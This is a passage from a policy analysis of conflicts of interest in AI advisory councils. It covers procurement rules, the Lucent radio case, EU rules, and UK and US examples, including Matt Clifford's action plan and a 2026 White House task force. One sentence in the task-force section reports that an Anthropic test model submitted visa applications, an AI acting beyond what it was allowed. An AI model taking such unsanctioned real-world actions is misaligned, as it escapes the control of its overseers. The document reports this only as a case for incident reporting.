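| Biased ground rules | A firm helps write the requirements for a contract it wants | A company that specifies an agency's computer equipment may not win the first contract to supply it | The cloud provider's executive drafts a minimum data center size |
| Unequal access to information | Government work gives a firm useful facts that its rivals lack | A company that studies lasers for an agency must not use other firms' confidential research to sell its own | The executive sees a rival's confidential prices |
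| Impaired objectivity | A firm judges something in which it has a stake | A company may not evaluate its own bid, or a competitor's, without safeguards | The provider that sold the first half of the capacity advises on whether to buy the second |

The contracting officer, who runs the purchase, must look for conflicts of interest early and deal with the serious ones before awarding the contract. One remedy is mitigation, such as giving every bidder the same information or keeping a company's advisory staff apart from the staff who write its bid. Separating the staff can protect a rival's secrets, but it doesn't fix biased ground rules, because the slanted requirement is already in the tender.

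The second remedy is exclusion. A company that writes the complete specifications for an existing product may not supply it, even as a subcontractor, until at least the end of the first production contract. Any ban must end on a fixed date or at a definite event. The third remedy is a waiver. A senior official can grant one if applying the rule would not be in the government's interest, but the request must be in writing and set out the extent of the conflict.

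Several exceptions apply to advisers. A company may describe its own product when the government asks. Companies acting as industry representatives may help refine a specification if officials supervise and control the work. A company that helped draft a description of the work may still bid if it is the only possible supplier, if it took part in developing the system, or if more than one contractor helped with the drafting. The last exception makes sense if the drafters are rivals who would notice each other's attempts to skew the description, but it is less reassuring if two large cloud providers draft a minimum size requirement that only they can meet.

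The wording may change soon because the government is rewriting the whole FAR. In August 2025 it posted *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025), interim wording for several parts, including the one that contains this subpart. Nearly all agencies have adopted this text, which keeps the conflict rules almost word for word.

A separate proposal in the Federal Register (2025), required by a 2022 law, would move the rules to the part of the FAR on improper business practices and define the three kinds of conflict. The interim text leaves that proposal for later, according to a Commerce Department memo (2025). An earlier rewrite, proposed in 2011 and withdrawn in 2021, would have let agencies accept the risk of impaired objectivity without a formal waiver, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (2025).

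Formal rulemaking began in June 2026 with the first of three releases, according to the White House budget office (OMB 2026). The second, in September, covered the part that now holds the conflict rules. Comments closed on October 19, and the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* gives no date for the final version. According to Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), the formal proposals have gone further than the interim wording, so a council should check the current text before copying a clause.

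### Lucent and the radios for Iraq

In 2004 the telecoms company Lucent was the design contractor for a radio network the US Army was building for emergency services in Iraq. According to GAO's *Lucent Technologies World Services Inc* (2005), the Army asked Lucent to compare the available technologies. (The GAO also rules on complaints about federal competitions.) Lucent looked at three and recommended a standard called TETRA. The Army agreed and asked Lucent to write the specification for the radios, which it delivered on July 22.

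The Army lost track of Lucent's July specification and in October invited bids using a different one. Sepura, a competing supplier, asked whether the competition was only for Motorola's design, since the requirements seemed to describe it. The Army suspended the competition and asked Lucent to help answer the bidders' questions, but Lucent refused because it intended to bid. An Army official then obtained Lucent's specification from colleagues, removed features that pointed to particular vendors, and reissued the tender on November 4. The next day the contracting officer barred Lucent from winning the contract, and on November 24 the Army awarded it to Sepura.

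Lucent argued that it had written the specification together with the Army, that the Army had changed it afterwards, that nobody had shown Lucent would gain an advantage, and that it didn't make the radios. The GAO rejected these arguments. The Army had commented on drafts, but that did not amount to supervising the work, and it had made only minor changes to about 16 items in a specification many pages long. An agency needs hard facts to show that a conflict exists, but it does not have to show what effect the conflict had, and even the appearance of an unfair advantage can justify exclusion.

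Lucent also complained that its design contract had contained no warning of a ban. The GAO held that the Army could impose one anyway. The Army had refused Lucent's request for a waiver, and when Lucent had chances to respond, it disputed the conflict instead of offering a plan to mitigate it.

The contracting officer was mainly worried that Lucent had known the requirements months before anyone else. The company finished its specification 15 weeks before other bidders saw the revised tender, and the Army chose a winner 20 days after that. But she based the ban on the specification, not on Lucent's earlier advice to choose TETRA, although that advice settled which kind of radio the Army would buy. An AI strategy council's work is usually more like that advice than like writing a specification.

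### The EU's gentler rule

European law starts from the opposite presumption. Under Article 41 of the EU's 2014 directive on public procurement, an authority that has taken advice from a bidder must make sure the bidder's involvement doesn't distort competition. It has to give the other bidders the relevant information it exchanged with the adviser and set a deadline that leaves them enough time to bid. It may exclude the adviser only if there is no other way to treat everyone equally, and only after giving the adviser a chance to show that its involvement could not distort competition.

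The principle comes from *Fabricom*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided on March 3, 2005. Belgium had automatically barred companies from bidding on public contracts for which they had done preparatory research or studies. The court found this disproportionate because it gave them no chance to show that their experience was harmless.

Under the European rule, the Army would probably have had to try publishing Lucent's work and giving bidders more than 20 days. This could have removed Lucent's head start, but extra time doesn't help a bidder whose product fails a slanted requirement. Officials would still have needed to find and remove such requirements. The EU's approach therefore suits a buyer with good technical staff, while the American ban is safer for one that depends on its adviser to explain the specification.

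### Why a strategy council usually falls outside both rules

A council's advice tends to be too general to fall under the rules on advisers who later bid. The American ban on bidding after helping to draft a work description covers material that leads to the description "directly, predictably, and without delay". If a council recommends spending $1,200m on computing and officials write the tender eight months later, the link is probably too loose for the ban to apply. The European rule covers advice on preparing a purchase, but a national strategy normally comes before any purchase is being prepared. Eric Schmidt's commission recommended budgets and didn't write tenders, so such a rule would have had little effect on the contracts that firms in his fund won.

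The American subpart restricts contractors, but a council member usually serves as an individual, and the member's employer has no contract for the advice. The Lucent ruling gives contracting officers broad discretion, so an officer who learned that an executive had drafted the requirements could still try to exclude the executive's employer. But the officer does not have to ask who sat on a council the year before.

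Much of the money is also not spent through purchases. In the invented program, line A is a purchase, but line B consists of grants to companies. US grants have their own rules, and Faegre Drinker's *Second Quarter 2026 Government Contracts Policy and Regulatory Review* (2026) reports that the White House budget office proposed sweeping changes to them in May. An equity investment such as Canada's in Cohere may involve no competition, and a tax exemption has no bidders to exclude. The EU's financial regulation, which covers money its own institutions spend, extends a test like the one in Article 41 to grants, but still only for those who helped prepare documents for the award.

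### Two EU partnerships

In two EU arrangements, industry associations advise on research programs and their members then apply for the money. One is the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership, set up in 2021 between the European Commission and Adra, an association founded by five European AI, data and robotics networks. Adra's members include companies, universities and research institutes. The Commission planned to contribute up to €1.3bn by 2030, and Adra's side was to match it.

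Adra drafts a research agenda and suggests topics. The Commission writes the work program, which sets out what applicants can get money for, and adopts it after representatives of national governments vote on it. Independent experts score the applications, which can come from Adra's members or from other organizations. The association therefore influences the program's design but not the awards, much like a strategy council.

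The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body, buys supercomputers and funds research on them. Its members are the EU, participating countries and a few industry associations. Under its 2021 regulation, the associations can appoint up to half of the group that advises on research, but the Commission and the participating countries vote on the programs. That is a stronger safeguard than the Innovative Medicines Initiative had, where the drug industry shared control of the board. Companies and laboratories in the associations can still join consortia that apply for research grants. EuroHPC buys its machines by tender, so the rules on bidders who gave advice apply to those purchases.

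In a 2024 audit of EU support for AI, the European Court of Auditors found that the Commission had increased spending on AI research but had not raised much more private co-financing, and that it monitored the results poorly. Associations are supposed to bring private money to a partnership as a large part of their contribution, so the co-financing shortfall weakens the case for giving them a special role. The audit covered coordination, spending and results, but did not test whether the associations steered topics toward their members. Counting members among the winners wouldn't settle that either, because the associations include many of Europe's leading laboratories.

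### Four safeguards for line A

A government can write its own rules to fill the gap that purchasing law leaves. Suppose it buys line A of the invented program in two halves of $600m, and the cloud provider expects to win a third of each.

The first safeguard is to publish the draft conditions, along with the evidence behind them, and give everyone 60 days to object. This works because a rival with money at stake will often read a draft more carefully than an official does, as Sepura's question about the Motorola design shows. It adds two months, and suppliers will put less in writing if competitors can read it, so officials may have to publish prices only as averages. Publication won't expose an oversized budget, because every bidder gains from one.

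A limited bidding ban is more drastic. The government could bar any company whose employee helped to draft line A's conditions from the first $600m, including as a subcontractor, and let it compete for the second half. If the cloud provider's employee helped with the drafting, the company would lose about $200m in expected sales. If only three firms could supply capacity on this scale, the ban would leave two bidders, and if that raised the price by 5%, the government would pay another $30m for the first half. Members should know about the ban before they accept a seat, even though the Army faced no consequences for failing to warn Lucent.

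The ban would not work for the chipmaker, which is expected to sell 60% of the chips for line A. Nearly every bidder would need its products, so barring it as a subcontractor could leave the government with no credible bids. The only practical option is to keep its executive out of the drafting.

A separate award panel is cheap by comparison. Four officials who never sat on the council or worked for it could judge the bids for $1m a year, assuming each costs $250,000. They would lack the council's background knowledge, but the published evidence could supply most of it. The draft would still have to be checked, because the panel can only apply the conditions it receives, and if those conditions fit one provider, honest judges will choose that provider.

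Finally, the government can set conditions that no single firm can meet alone. If no supplier may provide more than a third of line A, at least three must take part, and the cloud provider can win at most $400m. Without the cap, a requirement that favors it might win it the whole $1,200m. Officials should also be able to name at least three unrelated firms that could meet each technical condition. The cap's drawback is that the largest AI models need many thousands of chips linked together, and three medium-sized clusters may not be able to replace a large one. Rivals who bid jointly also compete less on price. A program meant mainly for university researchers could easily accept the cap, but one meant to train very large models probably could not.

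### Do bans drive away the best advisers?

Companies and the officials who rely on them object that the firms with the most useful knowledge are also the most likely to bid, so a ban will leave a council with second-rate advisers. The Lucent case supports this objection, because the Army's best-informed adviser wanted to compete and so stopped helping just as bidders were asking difficult questions.

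The objection is strong against a ban on everyone who talks to the council, but much weaker against one that covers only drafting. With $200m at stake, the cloud provider would almost certainly choose to give evidence rather than draft, which is the role it ought to have. It would still want to be heard, because the council might otherwise set a deadline that the provider can't meet. The American exceptions for product data and supervised industry representatives follow the same reasoning. The Army managed without Lucent, thanks partly to the specification it had already paid for and partly to a competitor's question.

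But this reply assumes there are competitors to ask. A small country that insists on a domestic supplier may have only one, and excluding it would leave nobody to buy from. The American rule lets a sole supplier help write the requirements and then provide the system. With only one supplier, a bidding ban is pointless, and the government has to protect itself in the contract by checking the supplier's costs and paying only as the capacity comes into use.

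## Checking whether safety lost its place

A council could follow every rule on who may sit, vote and bid and still give safety too little weight, for example by recommending less testing than the government first planned. Somebody therefore has to compare the program's safety provisions before the council met with those in its report, and try to work out why any of them changed.

### Three explanations for a cut in safety

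If testing loses priority while a council is at work, its members' interests could well be a cause. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $50m a month. A three-month test before release would delay $150m of income, while other people would bear most of the harm from any fault the test would have caught. An adviser from that company could set testing back without opposing it, by asking for a firm date for new computing capacity and suggesting that the details of testing can wait. The first drug user-fee laws had a similar result, because they paid for faster reviews but not for monitoring drugs already on sale.

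But companies may know the dangers best, because their staff use the newest models before anyone outside does and see them fail. Some firms have also asked for more oversight. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, OpenAI urged policymakers to give the government's testing center more money and support. A careful developer also has a commercial reason to want rules, because they would bind its careless rivals. If this explanation is right, a council without people from AI companies would know less about what to test for, and safety could suffer.

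Alternatively, the advisers may have little effect, because politicians choose both them and the priorities. Ministers appoint investors if they want faster growth or safety researchers if they worry about accidents, and then get the advice they expect, as the US energy secretary probably did from his climate group. In that case, conflict-of-interest rules could still stop a firm from steering a contract to itself, but they would do little for safety.

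More than one of these explanations can be true of the same program. Documents can help separate them by showing when a change first appeared and who asked for it.

| What the documents show | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| Ministers had already cut testing in the council's terms of reference | Politicians set the priority |
| The cut first appears in the council's report and matches requests from members who gain by it | Members' interests mattered |
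| Members asked for binding tests that would cost their own employers money | Companies contributed what they knew about the dangers |
| The council recommended strict tests and ministers dropped them | Politicians set the priority, perhaps after lobbying |
| People with nothing to gain asked for the same cut as the companies | The cut may have been sensible |

A cut can make sense because testers are scarce. If a country has 50 people who can test advanced models, a laboratory may not be able to spend $200m well in its first few years.

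### What research on industry influence has found

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influence over which subjects officials consider, as a way industry shapes policy. Thirteen named advocacy, ten influence over academics and nine the control of information. The experts mainly feared that governments would end up with no rules, weak rules or rules that favored some goals over others. The interviews, now two years old, are evidence of what experts believe and can't show how often such influence succeeds. But if agenda-setting is as important as the experts thought, some of the influence happens before a government writes a council's terms of reference, when there may be no documents to compare.

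Companies may also use safety itself to avoid regulation, as Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025). In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues summarize them as arguing that technical statements about AI safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that favor AI firms. A council's report might discuss safety tests at length because its members want companies to run the tests themselves, in place of a law. The argument describes how this could work, but a company may publish its own tests simply to find faults, and outsiders couldn't tell which motive it had from the tests alone.

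Tran and colleagues studied the comments that companies and others submit when US agencies ask for input on AI rules. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposals and requests for information, and analyzed the 2,664 that were substantial. The companies' comments contained less technical material than other groups' comments, although they should contain more if companies were trying to overwhelm officials with it. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil-society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as individual companies did. The companies mostly cited websites, and cited research articles 83% less often than websites.

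The study therefore found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. That finding calls for caution because trade associations represent many of the same companies and cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate. The study also measured citations rather than influence. A company can report something useful from its own experience without citing anything, and it can reach officials in ways that a study of public comments would miss, such as lobbying, the press, testimony to Congress or a seat on an advisory council.

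Even a close match between what a company asked for and what a government did is weak evidence of influence. Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, has argued that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture, because officials may have wanted the same thing for their own reasons. None of this research shows that company influence has caused a government to weaken its AI safety policy, though it does show several ways that could happen.

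### Recording the position before and after

A careful check compares five sets of documents:

1. the government's position before it asked for advice, including its last budget, its promises and the council's terms of reference;
2. the submissions of members, companies and everyone else;
3. the council's report;
4. the government's response;
5. the budget and any new laws a year or two later.

For each stage, the person checking should record the safety share, the amount of money, the deadlines and the binding conditions, which a company must meet to receive money or release a model. They should then list the proposals that disappeared between stages, because readers of a final report can't see what it leaves out.

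In the invented program, suppose the government's outline and the council's report compare like this.

| What to record | Government's outline | Council's report |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program | $2,000m | $2,000m |
| Line A, computing | $1,200m | $1,340m |
| Line C, safety | $200m | $60m |
| Safety share | 10% | 3% |
| Uses of the word "safety" | 24 | 61 |
| First computing capacity opens | Within 18 months | Within nine months |
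| Safety laboratory opens | Within 12 months | No date |
| Companies that train models on line A machines | Must submit them for testing before release | Should follow a voluntary code |

Safety lost $140m, a deadline and the only condition that a company could break, but a reader who searched the report for "safety" would conclude that the council had taken it more seriously than the government did.

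The submissions help explain the changes. Suppose the model developer's executive asked for the voluntary code, and the executives of the chipmaker and the cloud provider asked for the earlier computing date. Two universities proposed a public register of AI accidents, which the report doesn't mention. Nobody asked in writing for a smaller line C, and that cut may simply have funded the increase in line A. This pattern fits the view that members' interests mattered, but it could mislead. If the finance ministry had already told the council to speed up computing and avoid new duties on companies, the executives may only have supported the ministers' decision. The checker should therefore ask for drafts, minutes and any instructions from ministers.

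The safety share can mislead too. If the council had doubled the program to $4,000m and left line C at $200m, the share would fall to 5% even though no tests were cut. That might still be a problem if the extra computing produced more models to test, so the record should include both the amount and the share. A council could also raise the share by relabeling other spending. If it counted $140m of guards, locks and cybersecurity for data centers as safety, line C would be back at $200m with no more money for testing models. The government should define what counts as safety before the council meets.

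An outside auditor should make the comparison, because the council's staff would be judging work they had helped write. It would take one person a few weeks at most and cost far less than any of the safeguards on bidding.

### Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan

Within days of the 2024 election, the new British government asked Matt Clifford to write an AI plan. Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in technology start-ups. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, and had helped to set up the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests powerful models. He therefore had an investor's interest in public support for AI, but he also knew more than most people about its dangers.

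He led the review from July 22 to September 3, 2024. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published his interests on October 10, five weeks after his role ended, in response to a freedom of information request. In DSIT's *Response* (2024), officials said they held no total count of the conflicts they had identified, and pointed to the safeguards in his terms of appointment. They withheld the value of his shares as personal data.

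The published list was incomplete. An updated version, DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), names about 40 companies in which he had invested directly. It names Entrepreneur First but not the companies that the firm had backed. The investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale later obtained that list, and its article *Revealed* put the number at 449, by coincidence the same as The New York Times' count of David Sacks's AI-related investments. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that the department had kept the firm's investments private because they were commercially sensitive. Clifford also sat on the advisory board of an AI investment fund run by the consultancy Hakluyt. openDemocracy reported that during the review he co-chaired a Downing Street meeting with the heads of major AI companies, alongside a government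 adviser who still had a stake in that fund.

When he became the prime minister's AI adviser in January 2025, he accepted much more detailed conditions. He could make no new AI investments and had to stay out of purchasing decisions. He agreed to sell his shares in Faculty, a British AI company, for no more than their value when he signed, and had sold them by late February. For ten weeks after he left, he could not advise Entrepreneur First on AI investments.

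These conditions were stricter and clearer than Sacks's waivers, but they came after he had written the plan and mostly covered particular investments and contracts. He also had to leave any discussion in which he had a financial interest. It's hard to see how anyone could apply that rule to an adviser on AI in general whose firm had stakes in 449 technology companies.

#### What he proposed

Eight of the 50 recommendations Clifford made in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) are in the section on safety, regulation and trust. He wanted the government to support and expand the AI Safety Institute, fund AI expertise at regulators, invest in tools for checking AI systems, and quickly clarify how it would regulate the most powerful models. Other proposals in the section favored faster adoption. Regulators would report each year on how they had enabled innovation and growth.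 If that was not enough, the government should consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" that could let companies test products under licenses that override existing rules.

The deadlines suggest that safety had a lower priority. Clifford asked for a twentyfold expansion of public computing by 2030, starting within six months, and a long-term infrastructure plan in the same period. None of his eight recommendations on safety and regulation includes a sum of money, and only one has a regular deadline, for an annual report on innovation and growth. But the safety institute already existed and needed money more than a timetable, and he praised it as a source of British influence.

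He also proposed a state unit whose work would include investing in promising start-ups. Entrepreneur First owns shares in such companies. This is a sector-wide interest, though he may have believed, as many people did, that Britain needed its own AI companies.

#### What the government did

The UK government published its response on January 13, 2025, the same day as the plan. It partly agreed with two recommendations and answered a third, on copyright, by pointing to a consultation it had already begun, although critics said it had accepted everything. On safety, it promised more than Clifford had asked for. It said it would consult on a law covering the most powerful models, and that it intended to establish the safety institute in law so that a later government could not easily close it.

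Ministers had already announced plans for such legislation in the King's Speech on July 17, 2024, five days before Clifford began his review. But that August the new government shelved £1.3bn of computing projects that its predecessor had promised.

| Subject | Before the plan | Clifford's proposal | Government's response | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institute | Already testing models | Support and expand it | Agreed, and intended to make it statutory | £240m and over 100 researchers, with no mention of statutory status |
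| Law on the most powerful models | Promised | Clarity, quickly | Consultation promised | No mention |
| Public computing | £1.3bn of projects shelved | Twentyfold increase by 2030 | Agreed | New supercomputer running in Bristol, with more on the way |
| Support for British AI companies | No dedicated unit | New state unit | Agreed | Up to £500m |

The last column comes from a progress report, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), in which ministers said they had met 38 of the 50 commitments. By then the institute had tested 30 advanced models. The report's section on safety and regulation covers the institute, an £11m fund for new ways of checking AI systems, and a proposed scheme to try out products "that current regulation hinders". It does not mention the promised law or the institute's statutory status.

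Safety did fairly well in the budget. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the 2025 settlement included £2bn to carry out the plan, of which £240m (12%) went to the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute. That is slightly higher than the invented program's original 10% share for safety. But the prime minister's foreword to the progress report describes the £2bn as money for computing alone. If the institute's £240m and the £500m for companies came on top, the safety share would be about 9%.

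Neither figure shows whether safety gained or lost, because no £2bn program existed before the plan. The best comparison would be the institute's own budget in each year since 2023, adjusted for the work it has taken on.

The British record therefore gives mixed support to all three explanations. Funding for computing returned after Clifford recommended it, which suggests that his advice mattered, although ministers may have found the money for other reasons. Clifford, who had large investments in AI, also recommended more support for testing, and the institute got it. The binding part of the safety policy disappeared after ministers had promised it in response to his plan. That timing points to politicians more than to Clifford, but it doesn't rule out lobbying. Ministers met the Startup Coalition, an industry group with Google among its funders, about once a month to discuss regulation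 and copyright, according to Democracy for Sale, and Entrepreneur First's chief operating officer sat on the coalition's board.

Clifford left the adviser's job in 2025 but remained chair of ARIA, according to TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025). In September 2026 he took a job managing international affairs at Anthropic. He at first kept the ARIA post, promising to step aside from any ARIA business involving Anthropic. The chair of the House of Commons science committee called this a "clear conflict of interest". Within days Clifford resigned from ARIA, though he agreed to stay until November 6 while ministers looked for a successor, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*. In the Business and Trade Committee's letter *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), MPs asked what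 assessment officials had made before approving the arrangement.

The ten-week limit from his earlier job had expired long before, and it covered investment advice, not employment. A job that began 20 months after the plan came out is almost no evidence of why he wrote what he did in 2024. But an adviser can hope for a future job with a company, and a register of present interests would not record that hope.

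### The White House task force and its risk report

A test of the method is under way in the United States. In early October 2026, President Trump named four officials to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can't make rules itself.

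The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that it also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science council, PCAST. The report will cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, cites Bloomberg's report of a White House account that legislation and regulation did not come up that day.

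Nearly all of PCAST's 13 members have a stake in more spending on computing. The council may still know a great deal about the risks. Its members run companies that attackers target every day, and in the report's first area, better security would help them as well as the public. The third area is more awkward because a recommendation on accountability could impose duties on the members' companies.

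#### The accord

The task force is also responsible for carrying out an agreement that AI companies had already signed. On September 29 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who sits on PCAST, along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, lists four practices that it recommends to developers:

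- internal controls that track dangerous abilities, for example in biology, and block cyberattacks;
- a dedicated team to run those controls;
- an outside auditor to check that they work;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and review the audits.

The outside auditor is a real concession, since an auditor could embarrass a company. But the accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding", and the companies that signed it already followed several of the practices. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord, but the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies. Company representatives will meet regularly to set safety standards, which is close to what Yew and Judge warned about. Engineers who understand the systems would also be likely to meet this way if they were trying to agree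 on good practice.

Emil Michael, a defense official, is building a system for developers to report breaches and other incidents. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. If someone can enforce it, a duty to report would be a stronger safety measure than most of the accord.

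Investors and founders liked the overall approach. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reports that the Associated Press found many of them in high spirits at a San Francisco technology week in October. Their approval shows that the policy suits them, but it doesn't show that they caused it.

#### The testing center

The government's ability to test AI systems is weaker than the accord's language suggests. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a part of the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models, gets $10m a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute now runs it as well. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISSI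 had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

The center may also be losing some independence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or hold back findings to please the industry. The White House attributed the change to trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department, and some people think being closer to the president could bring the center influence and money.

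Kratsios also co-chairs PCAST, so if the move goes ahead, he will help lead the council that writes the risk report and will also supervise people who test the models. He may do both jobs fairly, but a report that depended on the center's findings would have no independent check on them.

#### What to compare in February

The United States has no single AI program from which to calculate a safety share, so the center's budget has to serve as a substitute. The table shows the situation in autumn 2026, before PCAST has reported.

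| Measure | Autumn 2026 | Evidence that safety had gained |
|---|---|---|
| Testing center's budget | $10m a year | A larger sum in the budget, not just in the report |
| Test results | The center has stopped publishing | A date for publishing again |
| Control of the center | Commerce Department, with informal reports to the White House | A right to publish without White House approval |
| Outside audits | Voluntary, under the accord | A legal duty, with rules on who may be an auditor |
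| Reports of incidents | System under construction | A deadline and a penalty |

The center's troubles began before the task force asked PCAST for advice, so the risk report can't have caused them. Council members may have influenced policy privately, but the public record of the center's decline contains no evidence of that.

If PCAST recommends only voluntary measures, its report will not show whether the members' interests were responsible. Trump had called for "tremendous self-policing" before the task force commissioned the report, and members who agreed with him or wanted to please him would recommend the same thing. A recommendation for compulsory tests would be more informative, because it would go against both the president's approach and the apparent interests of several members. It would support the view that people from AI companies sometimes put what they know about the dangers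 ahead of their own interests.

The members' written comments and the drafts would help explain either result. FACA gives the public a right to ask for PCAST's records but not the task force's, so if the task force drops a safety measure that PCAST recommended, outsiders may never learn who asked for it to be dropped.
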